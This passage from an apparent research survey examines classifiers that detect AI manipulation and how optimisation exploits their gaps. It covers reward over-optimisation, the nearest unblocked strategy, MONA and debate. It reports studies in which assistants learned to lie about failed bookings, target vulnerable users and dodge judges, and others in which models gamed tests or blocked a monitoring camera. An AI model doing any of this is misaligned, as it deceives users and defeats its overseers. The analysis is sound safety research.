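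Harmless training data can also produce this effect. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on a small set of examples to use outdated names for birds. The training again activated much broader knowledge that the model already had, and in other conversations it behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by describing the telegraph as a recent invention.

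If detectors generalise in the same way, a few thousand examples of guilt trips and invented deadlines might teach a classifier the concept of an assistant that works against its user, which would cover many tactics it had never seen. But these experiments tested how models behave, not how they classify text, and developers can't choose which broad concept the training will teach. In the experiment with insecure code, the result depended on the apparent intention. A classifier that learned to detect malice would probably not flag the airline's questions, which show no sign of malice and came from training in which nobody intended harm.

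### How much the labels still matter

Fitted detectors outperformed prompted judges in the study by Jiang and colleagues, which looks like strong evidence against the idea that pretrained models have a rich concept of manipulation. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports that several studies from 2024 also found that prompted models were significantly worse than fitted ones at recognising propaganda techniques.

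However, the fitted detectors had also been pretrained. Jiang and colleagues also fitted simple classifiers to the same labels, using counts of words and word pairs and no pretraining.

| What the detector had to work with | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and a written question | At most 62% |
| Labels and word counts | 64% |
| Labels and pretraining | 79% |
| Labels, pretraining and the customer's message | 83% |

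Labels without pretraining did about as well as pretraining without labels, and the two together did much better. Pretraining may not explain the whole gap, because word counts also ignore the order of most words. But the results fit the view that pretraining supplies useful distinctions and labels indicate which one the developer means.

The origin of the labels also weakens the case against pretraining. Two prompted language models produced them, and human annotators mostly confirmed the labels on which both models agreed. Unlike the judges that scored 62%, these models were told which option the operator wanted to sell, and they checked each sentence separately. Prompted models could therefore recognise exploitation reliably when given the right information and a precise question, and the other judges scored low partly because they lacked that information.

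The agent that audited websites shows a similar pattern. Its main weakness was missing manipulative designs. When it found one, its explanation was correct more than 93% of the time in every category.

A model could apply general ideas from human text to a new technique, such as timed rewards, if someone described how it works. Human text includes ideas about consent, conditioning, hypnosis and trickery, as well as stories about imaginary forms of mind control. This partly answers the objection that human text contains only human tactics, though a model still can't have read about a technique nobody has discovered.

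Spotting the technique in a transcript is harder, because the model must first work out that something unusual is happening to the person. Researchers could test the two abilities separately by giving a model a transcript of a new technique with and without an explanation of how it works. If the model classifies it correctly only with the explanation, its concept covers the technique but it doesn't know enough about people to spot it. If it fails both times, its concept is too narrow. Developers would gain little from adding labelled transcripts if the model already has the concept but lacks that knowledge.

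### Understanding manipulation and being governed by the concept

Even a model that understands manipulation perfectly may not act on that understanding. Critics of Barnett's argument, including the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied that they had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and worried instead that it would not be motivated by them. Barnett had already said that he wasn't claiming otherwise. He argued that developers could now get a usable description of human values from a model, whatever the model's own goals were.

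In the customer-service experiments, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash were almost equally accurate at recognising exploitation in other models' replies, at 61.5% and 61.6%. But they behaved differently as sales assistants. A goal from the operator made Gemini 3.6 Flash exploit customers' money worries much more, with a τ of 21.6 percentage points. For GPT-5.4-mini, τ was −6.7 points. When the operator told it to sell a $120 seat reservation, GPT-5.4-mini once advised a customer who was short of money not to buy one. The two models' accuracy at recognising exploitation therefore did not predict how much they exploited people. However, a comparison of two models proves little, and each company's safety training may explain the difference.

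There is also evidence of this separation inside models. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* found that the ability to detect deception in a model's internal activity did not always come with the ability to control it. It also cites work by Galeone and colleagues on why models decline to answer some questions, which found that the direction representing whether a model knew about a subject was unrelated to the direction governing whether it refused. Finding a concept of manipulation with a probe would therefore not show that the concept affects what the model does.

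A detector can have the same problem. A model may represent that a customer is being steered, yet give the conversation a low score because its training tied the score to angry words or false deadlines. Developers who ask the model to explain manipulation will get a good answer and may conclude that the detector works. They would learn more by testing it on tactics left out of its training, especially if they plan to use its scores to train an assistant.

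## What optimisation does to the gaps in the concept

A detector's accuracy on held-out tactics is an average over conversations that researchers picked for testing. If developers train an assistant against the detector's score, training favours replies that influence customers without being flagged by the detector. Such replies can become the assistant's normal behaviour even if they are very rare in the test data.

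### One strategy in a thousand

Suppose the airline's developers generate many strategies for handling refund requests, score each by its voucher sales minus the classifier's penalty for manipulation, and keep the best. Suppose one strategy in 1,000 is a manipulation that the classifier doesn't flag and that outscores every honest option. A test of one random strategy has a 0.1% chance of finding such a manipulation. But if the candidates include even one, it will beat every honest strategy. The chance that N independent candidates include at least one is 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

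| Candidates searched | Chance that the search picks an unflagged manipulation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

A better classifier only delays the problem. If it missed a tenth as many manipulations, one strategy in 10,000 would be an undetected manipulation, and a search over 10,000 candidates would again pick one 63% of the time.

Replies from one model resemble each other, so 1,000 of them amount to fewer than 1,000 independent tries. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely in the next round, so a strategy that appears once by chance can become common.

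The calculation also assumes that the manipulation outscores every honest option. If a plain explanation led as many customers to accept vouchers, the search would not favour manipulation. A plain explanation is at a disadvantage here, because the airline's assistant has to persuade people to accept $150 vouchers when they could have $420.

Some classifier errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that equals the true value plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so picking the highest-scoring candidate does no harm, however many candidates there are. But a classifier that is right about 99.9% of strategies can do great harm if its few errors are on the most profitable ones.

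### The nearest unblocked strategy

Developers usually respond to a bad tactic by penalising it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that this tends to produce a similar tactic. If a system's best option is X and developers add a penalty that covers X, the next-best option may be X′, the strategy most similar to X that avoids the penalty. An assistant that loses reward for inventing deadlines might start mentioning real but irrelevant ones. The developers penalise those too, and the assistant seems fine until it becomes capable of new strategies.

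*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why the replacement is likely to resemble the banned behaviour. The system was attempting the banned behaviour, so that behaviour probably earned a high reward. Strategies that work in a similar way will probably earn a high reward too.

Arbital's entry lists three conditions for the problem to recur:

- The system searches for whatever achieves a goal, so that another route to the same goal will do when one is blocked.
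- The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of a banned strategy. In noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre works, because one can check that no other square is nearly equivalent.
- The system has no exact definition of what people value. A chess program knows exactly which positions count as winning, so its developers don't need an endless series of patches to define good play.

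Persuasion meets all three conditions when an assistant's reward depends on sales. Similarly, when a government bans a profitable scheme, companies often adopt one that barely complies.

A few labelled examples of bad strategies may not be enough for the system to avoid the rest. *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with the single word "poisonous", which covers a set of molecules with an extremely complicated shape. If the set of things people want to exclude is equally complicated, human-made examples are unlikely to cover every dimension in which strategies can vary.

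The argument therefore depends on how complicated the concept is for the system learning it. According to the entry, a single instruction to avoid what people consider bad would work if the system already had a complete concept of it. Pretraining has made it more plausible that a system could have such a concept of manipulation, but this helps only if the reward depends on that concept. A penalty based on eight cues leaves similar cues unpenalised, even if the model producing the penalty could explain what is wrong with them.

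Developers would also like to know in advance what a patch will do. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) is about predicting how far and in which direction a model will move after a specific change to its reward model. To measure the response, the researchers plant preferences in the reward model's training data in several doses, with a placebo for comparison.

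### Measuring over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a trusted score to compare with the one being optimised. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters and called it the gold reward. They used this model's judgments on 100,000 pairs of responses to train and check smaller proxy reward models, then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

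They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score changes the language model itself. The distance d between the original and the optimised model is the square root of their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward R, which starts at zero, closely followed

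R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α describes the initial gain and β how strongly further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the proxy, for example on its size. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 responses. It falls to 0.66 with 60,000 responses and to zero with 24 million. The proxy's score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

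Gao and colleagues attribute the two terms to different kinds of error. Random errors in the proxy cause some responses to be selected because they were overrated by chance. In the simple cases they analyse, this slows the rise of the gold reward but can't reverse it. They expect the fall to come mainly from responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. Similarly, a manipulation classifier that had learned to associate friendliness with honesty would push an assistant towards friendlier manipulation.

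Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more data also helped. But proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Developers of the classifiers described by El-Sayed and colleagues often have 100 to 10,000 examples, although learning one narrow concept may take fewer labels than learning general preferences.

Retraining the proxy on fresh labels also helps. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and retrain between them, the reinforcement learning formula gives an extra gold reward of βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same. Ten stages add 2.3βd, but another ten add only 0.7βd.

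These curves are probably too optimistic for manipulation. The labels in the experiments were correct by definition, because the gold model set the standard. Gao and colleagues point out that a mismatch between labels and what people want would cause further over-optimisation, which their method can't show. Annotators who approve the airline's question sequence create this mismatch. The researchers also note that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that the formulas may fail for models that can.

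### Later measurements

Several later studies found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

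In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions became less accurate almost immediately. Between training steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, training made 141 correct answers wrong and corrected only 4 wrong ones. The answers also became longer and looked more expert, with more citations and legal jargon.

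Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of data lets developers optimise. In their model, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the original model. Once K is well above log M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks harm. The logarithm makes extra labels a slow remedy. Doubling the gain that 600 comparisons allow would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion.

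The researchers tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human annotator and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, √log M explained 97–99% of the variation in the best gain, though plain log M fitted the results for the smallest proxy almost equally well. They have not yet tested the formula on human preferences or on models trained by reinforcement learning.

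Their theory probably underestimates the problem for manipulation. It treats the true values of responses as independent, so a response outside the labelled data is average in expectation. But responses that earn a high reward because annotators failed to notice the manipulation are likely to be worse than average.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can peak and then fall, but can also rise throughout, fall at once, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects for. They probably do for an assistant with a sales target, because it earns reward by persuading customers.

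### An assistant trained on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the study with the lying booking assistant, is an early demonstration of this with manipulation itself. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, in four kinds of task. In each round, the users rated its replies, and the researchers trained it towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones.

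| Task | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned | Model's turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish | 1 |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To lie about the booking, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of it | 2 |
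| Advising on whether to try something harmful | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks | 2 |
| Answering political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | 1 |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had behaved well in almost all the tasks beforehand. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

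The version with only 2% vulnerable users was based on the first task, because it is unrealistic to assume that everyone who discusses a personal problem wants encouragement to do harm. The vulnerable users' background descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model earned the most reward by encouraging only these users, since it would have lost the majority's approval by encouraging everyone. The model also learned to single out vulnerable users when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

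Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely detected the change, and in the version with 2% the scores were no different from the original model's. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge that filtered the training data. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a written list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the flagged conversations as examples of what not to do. No version was clearly best. In the booking task, the model replaced lying with discouragement, such as asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

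The model already used this tactic before the researchers added the judge, so it didn't have to invent anything. This is a very simple example of the nearest unblocked strategy, because filtering removed the conversations with the obvious tactic and left those with a milder one that also avoided bad ratings.

The judge failed for a different reason in two of the other tasks. It recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations about personal problems and politics, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained. Even a detector with few gaps may therefore be insufficient if training strengthens a tendency that is only weakly present in the examples it passes.

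All the users in the experiments were simulated, and the researchers call the set-up for harmful advice unrealistic. The model had only one or two turns in each conversation, and training with up to ten turns was too unstable to produce much more harm. The results therefore can't show whether training would lead a model to change someone's beliefs over months. The models were also small by current standards. The researchers expect stronger optimisation to make manipulation more effective, but a more capable judge might also recognise discouragement.

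Real products provide some suggestive evidence. The paper notes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take harmful actions occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback, though other features of those platforms could explain this. A later study, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), examines the misalignment that emerges under a related pressure, when language models compete for an audience.

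### Rewarding only what an approver can foresee

If optimisation finds the gaps in a detector, one response is to weaken the optimisation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this without requiring anyone to recognise the bad behaviour. Like path-specific objectives, the method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes a reason to cause harm.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system chooses its action at step i to maximise its present reward plus its expected later rewards,

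rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of rewards further in the future. MONA drops all the later terms and maximises

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is an approver's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The approver, who may be a person or another model, has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose a friendly opening question raises the chance that a customer eventually takes the voucher from 20% to 50%, and a sale earns 100 points. Ordinary training gives the question an average of 30 extra points, even if nobody knows why it works. Under MONA, the reward for the question depends only on how valuable the approver thinks it is. If the approver sees nothing special about it, the assistant gets no bonus for asking it and so has no reason to learn it, without anyone having to identify it as manipulation.

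Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. Given the same reward at each step, the model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but much higher on hidden, high-quality ones.

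In another setting, a model summarised loan applications and then approved or rejected them, and the training data rewarded it for using the applicant's nationality. With ordinary training, the model's decisions depended on nationality even though a monitor penalised any mention of it. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality and were about as accurate as possible without that information.

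The last setting was a simple grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the game once a box went in. An agent that planned far ahead used one box to block the camera and then scored twice. MONA's agent pushed in a single box and stopped. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent had to plan slightly further ahead to do the task well, but it could still do so without blocking the camera.

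MONA also rules out good strategies that the approver can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues mention that a system trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend the method for today's systems, where they consider better monitoring sufficient, but present it as preparation for much more capable ones. Developers of a sales assistant might lose revenue with MONA for the same reason, since any unexplained gain in sales would disappear, including gains from harmless improvements.

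MONA does not prevent harmful actions that are rewarded immediately. The paper gives the example of flattery that wins a good rating in the same reply, and the well-timed voucher offer could be another if the customer accepts at once. Under MONA, the news assistant would have no incentive to prepare the user for later arguments, but it would still learn to slant its answers if each exchange were rewarded for the 0.2-point shift it produced. Developers can make the steps smaller so that the approver can judge each one properly, but no step size helps if the effect of a single step is already invisible. MONA also only removes an incentive, so a model might keep a manipulative habit it acquired in some other way.

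Under MONA, the assistant still has a reason to mislead the approver about the action it is taking now. If the approver wrongly believes that a certain kind of reassurance helps customers, the assistant will learn to give it. MONA limits the assistant to long-term plans whose steps look good to the approver, so its safety is limited by how well the approver understands influence.

Compensating for poor understanding by basing approval on what happens after an action can bring back the behaviour that approval was meant to prevent. In the loan setting, the researchers let a fixed copy of a model complete the task and used its result as the approval, and the decisions became dependent on nationality again. Approval based entirely on real outcomes is ordinary reinforcement learning. A prediction market has a similar weakness, because traders may foresee that a plan will earn a high reward without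 pointing out that it does so by cheating.

People can't approve every reply a widely used assistant writes, so in practice the approver would probably be a model trained on their judgments. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid experiment and begins to study learned approval. A learned approver for a sales assistant would need its own concept of manipulation, and that concept would have gaps too. MONA would keep the assistant from exploiting those gaps through plans that are rewarded only later, but the assistant could still learn to write single replies that the approver wrongly rates highly.

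## Methods for extending the concept to new techniques

MONA limits how an assistant can exploit gaps in an approver's concept of manipulation but doesn't close them. To close the gaps, developers could train several candidate rules and have people choose among them, or reject unfamiliar influence until someone has checked it. They could also give the judge better evidence than a transcript, or write a principle general enough to cover techniques that nobody has listed.

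### Training several rules and choosing between them

Many rules fit the labels for familiar manipulation, but ordinary training produces only one, usually based on whatever feature is easiest to learn. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train several rules together and choose between them afterwards. Their method needs labelled examples and a set of unlabelled examples from the new setting. One network feeds several output heads, and head i makes its own prediction fᵢ. Training minimises

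Σ E(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ D(fᵢ)

where the first and last sums run over the heads and the middle one over pairs of different heads. E is a head's error on the labelled examples, so every head has to fit them. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled examples, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. D stops a head from giving every new example the same label, by penalising it when its share of each label departs from an expected share. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms.

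The mutual information is

I(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where a and b are the labels that the two heads give and the sum runs over all combinations of labels. Suppose each head flags half of the new messages. If the heads always agree, I is log 2, or about 0.69. It is also 0.69 if they always disagree, because one is then just the reverse of the other and both rely on the same feature. It falls to zero when one head's label reveals nothing about the other's. Minimising it therefore encourages the heads to use different features, such as pressure and harm.

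To choose a head, the method ranks the unlabelled examples by how much the heads disagree about them. A person labels the top few, and the developers keep the head that gets the most of these right.

The clearest result comes from photographs of birds. In the training photographs, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a network handled worst. A network with two heads reached 82.4% when they used 16 extra labels to choose between the heads. When they instead trained two separate networks and chose between them in the same way, accuracy was only 36.0%, probably because both had learned the background. On photographs of faces, the two-headed method reached 55.0%. A competing method reached 81.1% on the faces when the researchers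 tuned it with additional labels, but only 40.6% without them.

For manipulation, the unlabelled examples would have to include conversations in which the familiar features do not occur together, such as calm messages that harm the customer. Armstrong explains in the AXRP interview that the unlabelled data show which of the many possible rules are worth separating. His example uses labelled images that show either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but every curve of each digit also predicts the label. If the unlabelled images mix zeros with ones, the rules worth separating are the one based on the upper digit and the one based on the lower digit, but if they mix the left and right halves of digits, different rules matter.

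Unlabelled examples are easier to collect than labelled ones, because a company's records might contain the airline assistant's question sequence before anyone notices it. However, the records can't contain a technique until a system has used it, and by then some customers have already experienced it.

Labelling is a greater difficulty. If one head is a direct translator and the other a human simulator, they disagree only about conversations that annotators judge wrongly, and those are the conversations the method sends to annotators. As with majority votes, more labels would then make the method more likely to choose the human simulator.

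Developers could avoid this by examining what each head relies on. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, and a single training image was enough to tell which head used which. Inspecting manipulation classifiers in a similar way would let developers choose between a rule about pressure and a rule about harm without labelling any new technique. But seeing which part of an image a head uses is much easier than establishing that a head tracks harm to a customer.

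### One human choice in the coin game

Armstrong and colleagues used a related algorithm, ACE, on the coin game in which an ordinary agent learned to run to the right. ACE explored 50 new levels with coins in random places and recorded the first 50 steps of each, without learning whether anything earned a reward. It then produced two candidate reward functions that fit the original training, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

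One version of the agent maximised the average of the two reward functions. For another version, a person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each function and chose the function that rewarded the coin. This version then trained on the new kind of level for 100,000 steps, using the chosen function as its reward.

| Agent | What it learned from beyond the original levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
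|---|---|---|
| Simple program that moves or jumps right | Nothing | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | Nothing | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both functions | Unlabelled levels | 65.42% |
| ACE, chosen function | Unlabelled levels and one human choice | 71.70% |

The last agent turned back for coins it had passed, so it was pursuing them rather than just running into more of them. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. ACE is also proprietary, and the paper gives little detail about how it produces its candidates, which makes the result hard for others to check.

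The person could choose easily because anyone can recognise a coin. With the airline's assistant, a person would have to compare a typical conversation flagged by each rule and decide which rule captured manipulation. If the conversation flagged by the better rule contained only friendly questions, they might well reject that rule.

Averaging the rules' scores avoids having to choose one rule, but it may still reward manipulation. Only two of the five single-feature rules in the earlier example flag the well-timed voucher offer, so its average score is 0.4. Suppose a sale earns 100 points and the penalty is 200 times the score. Familiar manipulation, which scores 1, then gets −100, but the well-timed offer gets 100 − 0.4 × 200 = 20, which is more than an honest reply that sells nothing. Using the highest score from any rule would lower the offer's total to −100, but it would also block every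 reply that even one rule flags.

### Drawing a narrow boundary around acceptable influence

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked how to train classifiers whose concepts leave out very unusual cases. Such a conservative concept is a simple rule that admits as few cases as possible. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the idea with a guessing game in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also admits −1 and enormous odd numbers. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and admits far fewer cases, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" is narrower still. A list of the four known members would be narrowest, but it could never admit anything new.

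To detect new manipulation techniques, developers would draw a narrow boundary around acceptable influence and have the classifier flag anything outside it. If they drew the boundary around manipulation instead, the classifier would flag only tactics similar to known ones.

Arbital's main example is a system that has to make a safe burrito after seeing five burritos and five other objects. The simplest rule might allow a poisoned burrito if none of the other objects was a poisoned burrito. The developers could add examples of different poisons, but they might never cover them all. A conservative rule could exclude even unlisted poisons because none of the five approved burritos contained any poison. Similarly, if no example of honest advice exploits a customer's tiredness, a conservative rule might exclude an offer timed to do so, even if the developers had never thought about timing.

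A rule for identifying manipulation has to account for how the evidence was produced, because two identical transcripts can have different origins. A human airline agent may ask a series of questions out of politeness, while an AI assistant asks the same questions in the same order because training selected the order that sold the most vouchers. A classifier given only the text can't distinguish these cases, so it would also need information about how the assistant was trained or how it chose the reply.

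Even a narrow boundary around approved examples may include something dangerous that strong optimisation could find. Each of the airline's questions is friendly and true, much like the approved examples, and a search for sales could find the sequence among millions of ordinary-looking replies. Arbital suggests treating an option as exceptional if it is the only approved one with the property the search was looking for. If one of 1,000 similar openings sold far more vouchers than the rest, developers could send it for review without knowing why it worked. This method would also flag an opening that sold more because it was unusually clear, so someone would still have to distinguish clear openings from manipulative ones.

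### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

A classifier can report that its training examples don't determine how to label an unusual case, instead of rejecting the case. Taylor and colleagues call this inductive ambiguity identification. They illustrate the need for it with a well-known story about a network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. The Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to measure brightness. A better system would have detected that it had no examples of Soviet tanks under clouds and requested one.

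MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) describes KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. A KWIK learner must either answer accurately or output "I don't know", which it can do only a limited number of times. A simple version keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and answers only when all of them agree.

In the example with five yes-or-no features, the learner would ask about each of the 30 open combinations once and then never make a mistake, if the labels were correct and the five features determined the answer. But timing isn't one of the features. If an assistant waits until the customer is tired to make an otherwise harmless-looking suggestion, the learner receives the same combination as for honest advice and accepts the suggestion without asking.

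Taylor and colleagues describe the same obstacle for Bayesian classifiers, which assign probabilities to different settings of a model. These classifiers become uncertain about the right cases only if the model includes the relevant variable, such as brightness in the story about tanks. Neural networks, by contrast, are often highly confident about cases unlike any they have seen, so the common practice of abstaining when a classifier's confidence falls below a threshold may not catch these cases.

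Conformal prediction gives a more precise guarantee. It produces a set of possible labels for each case, and in the long run the set includes the correct label in, say, 95% of cases. An ambiguous message would often get both "manipulative" and "acceptable", and developers could send it to a person for review. The guarantee requires future cases to resemble past ones, in the sense that their order carries no information. This condition fails when people or models adapt to the classifier. Taylor and colleagues mention spammers who rewrite their messages to evade filters, and an assistant trained against a manipulation score does much the same. Even if the guarantee held, a 5% error rate would allow up to 50,000 errors in a million conversations, and optimisation would favour the errors that increase the assistant's reward.

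### The cost of refusing what is unfamiliar

Even if a classifier can detect unfamiliar influence, developers still have to decide how to handle it. Suppose an assistant writes 100,000 replies a day, 5% of them are unlike anything in the approved examples, and 1% of those are manipulative. Blocking all the unfamiliar replies would stop 50 manipulative ones and 4,950 acceptable ones. Having people review them instead, at three minutes each, would take 250 hours a day and require more than 30 full-time reviewers. The reviewers might also approve many of the 50 manipulative replies.

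The acceptable replies would include much of what makes an assistant useful. A tutor might find a better way to explain fractions to a particular child, or a user might ask for arguments about a law passed last week. A strict filter would also favour established opinions, because the arguments for them are more likely to be among the approved examples.

The downside of caution depends on what the assistant does instead. The airline's assistant can fall back on a plain explanation of both offers, which doesn't hurt the customer but loses the airline some voucher sales. A tutor that falls back on the textbook explanation may not help a pupil who has already read it. Caution also has less of a downside during training, where developers can drop an unfamiliar reply without leaving anyone waiting for an answer. The assistant would then be less likely to learn new manipulative techniques, but also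 new ways of teaching.

One commenter on Arbital's entry suggested a classifier that penalises wrongly accepted cases 100 times as heavily as wrongly rejected ones. With that ratio, the classifier should accept a reply only if its probability of being manipulative is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. This would make it much stricter with mild forms of known tactics. But if it wrongly gave the airline's questions a 0.1% probability of being manipulative, it would still accept them, because a higher penalty doesn't correct the estimate.

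### Critiques and debates

Developers could also help annotators notice problems they would otherwise miss. In the critique method, a second model reads the conversation and points out possible problems to the annotator. In debate, two models argue over whether a reply was manipulative, and the annotator decides after hearing both. Developers hope that checking an objection is easier than finding it unaided. For example, a critic model with access to the company's records could point out that the assistant always offers its voucher after a long wait, and the annotator could confirm this from the recorded times.

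Debate works only if one of the models can find the relevant fact and the person judging can check it. Nobody at the airline knows why the question sequence sells vouchers. If the debaters don't know either, they will debate its friendly wording and true statements, and the judge will probably decide that the sequence isn't manipulative.

The debaters can also influence the judge, using the same abilities that make an assistant persuasive. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems' advantage over human debaters came mostly from speed and length. Equal word limits and unlimited reading time would reduce that advantage, but they would not prevent a technique from working in a short message. If developers reward a critic during training whenever the annotator agrees with it, the critic may learn to make honest advice look manipulative.

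Researchers could test whether critiques help annotators detect the hidden goals behind the neutral-sounding recommendations in Jiang and colleagues' customer-service experiments. The two annotators in those experiments could hardly detect these goals unaided. Researchers could give one group of annotators honest critiques, another group critiques designed to mislead, and a third group none. Critiques would be a useful aid if the honest ones raised accuracy much more than the misleading ones lowered it.

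### Telling people what the assistant wants

Telling people about the assistant's goal and tactics is a simpler aid, and the evidence for it is better. Smith and colleagues had 488 people ask an AI for advice on a subject such as managing money. The AI had a hidden, harmful objective, such as pushing them towards risky decisions. For 238 participants, the interface gave a warning after the third reply. It labelled manipulative replies and let participants open an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's objective than those of the 250 who had no warnings.

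The warnings relied on the AI's own plan, which named at most one tactic for each reply. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies without the plan, they agreed only moderately, with agreement scores between 0.352 and 0.486, where 1 is perfect. So even people who know the list of tactics well have trouble identifying them from the text.

The interface would have no name or explanation to show for a novel technique, but it could still reveal the AI's objective, for instance that the airline's assistant earns a reward for each voucher. The experiment disclosed goals and tactics together, so it doesn't show how much disclosing the goal alone would protect people. Both groups also talked to the same manipulative AI, so the warnings may have worked partly by making people distrust everything it said. A test with an honest adviser would show whether the warnings also lead people to reject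 good advice.

### Measuring what happens to people

A judge can measure the assistant's effect on customers' choices instead of reading the transcript. Developers would randomly assign some customers to the assistant and others to a plain explanation of the two offers, then compare what each group chose. If the question sequence raised the share who took the voucher from 20% to 50%, about 40 customers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. This method doesn't require anyone to recognise the technique, and it doesn't rely on an annotator whom the assistant could persuade.

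Detecting smaller effects requires many more people. Smith and colleagues calculated that about 130 people per group would be enough to detect the difference they expected, nearly 8 points on a 100-point scale of belief. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 1,900 per group, and no trial of a practical size could detect the news assistant's daily shifts.

The comparison measures influence, manipulative or not. A clear explanation of a voucher's advantages could change as many choices as a trick. Developers could use Tarsney's test to distinguish the two, but they would again have to find a fair way to present the information.

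Training the assistant on customers' later judgments would create another problem. If it were penalised whenever a customer regretted the voucher, it could learn to offer fewer bad vouchers, but it could also learn to make customers feel pleased with a bad choice. Regret would then fall while the harm remained. Developers could keep some measurements out of training and use them to check the assistant, since it wouldn't have been optimised to score well on them.

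### Whether the influence could be disclosed

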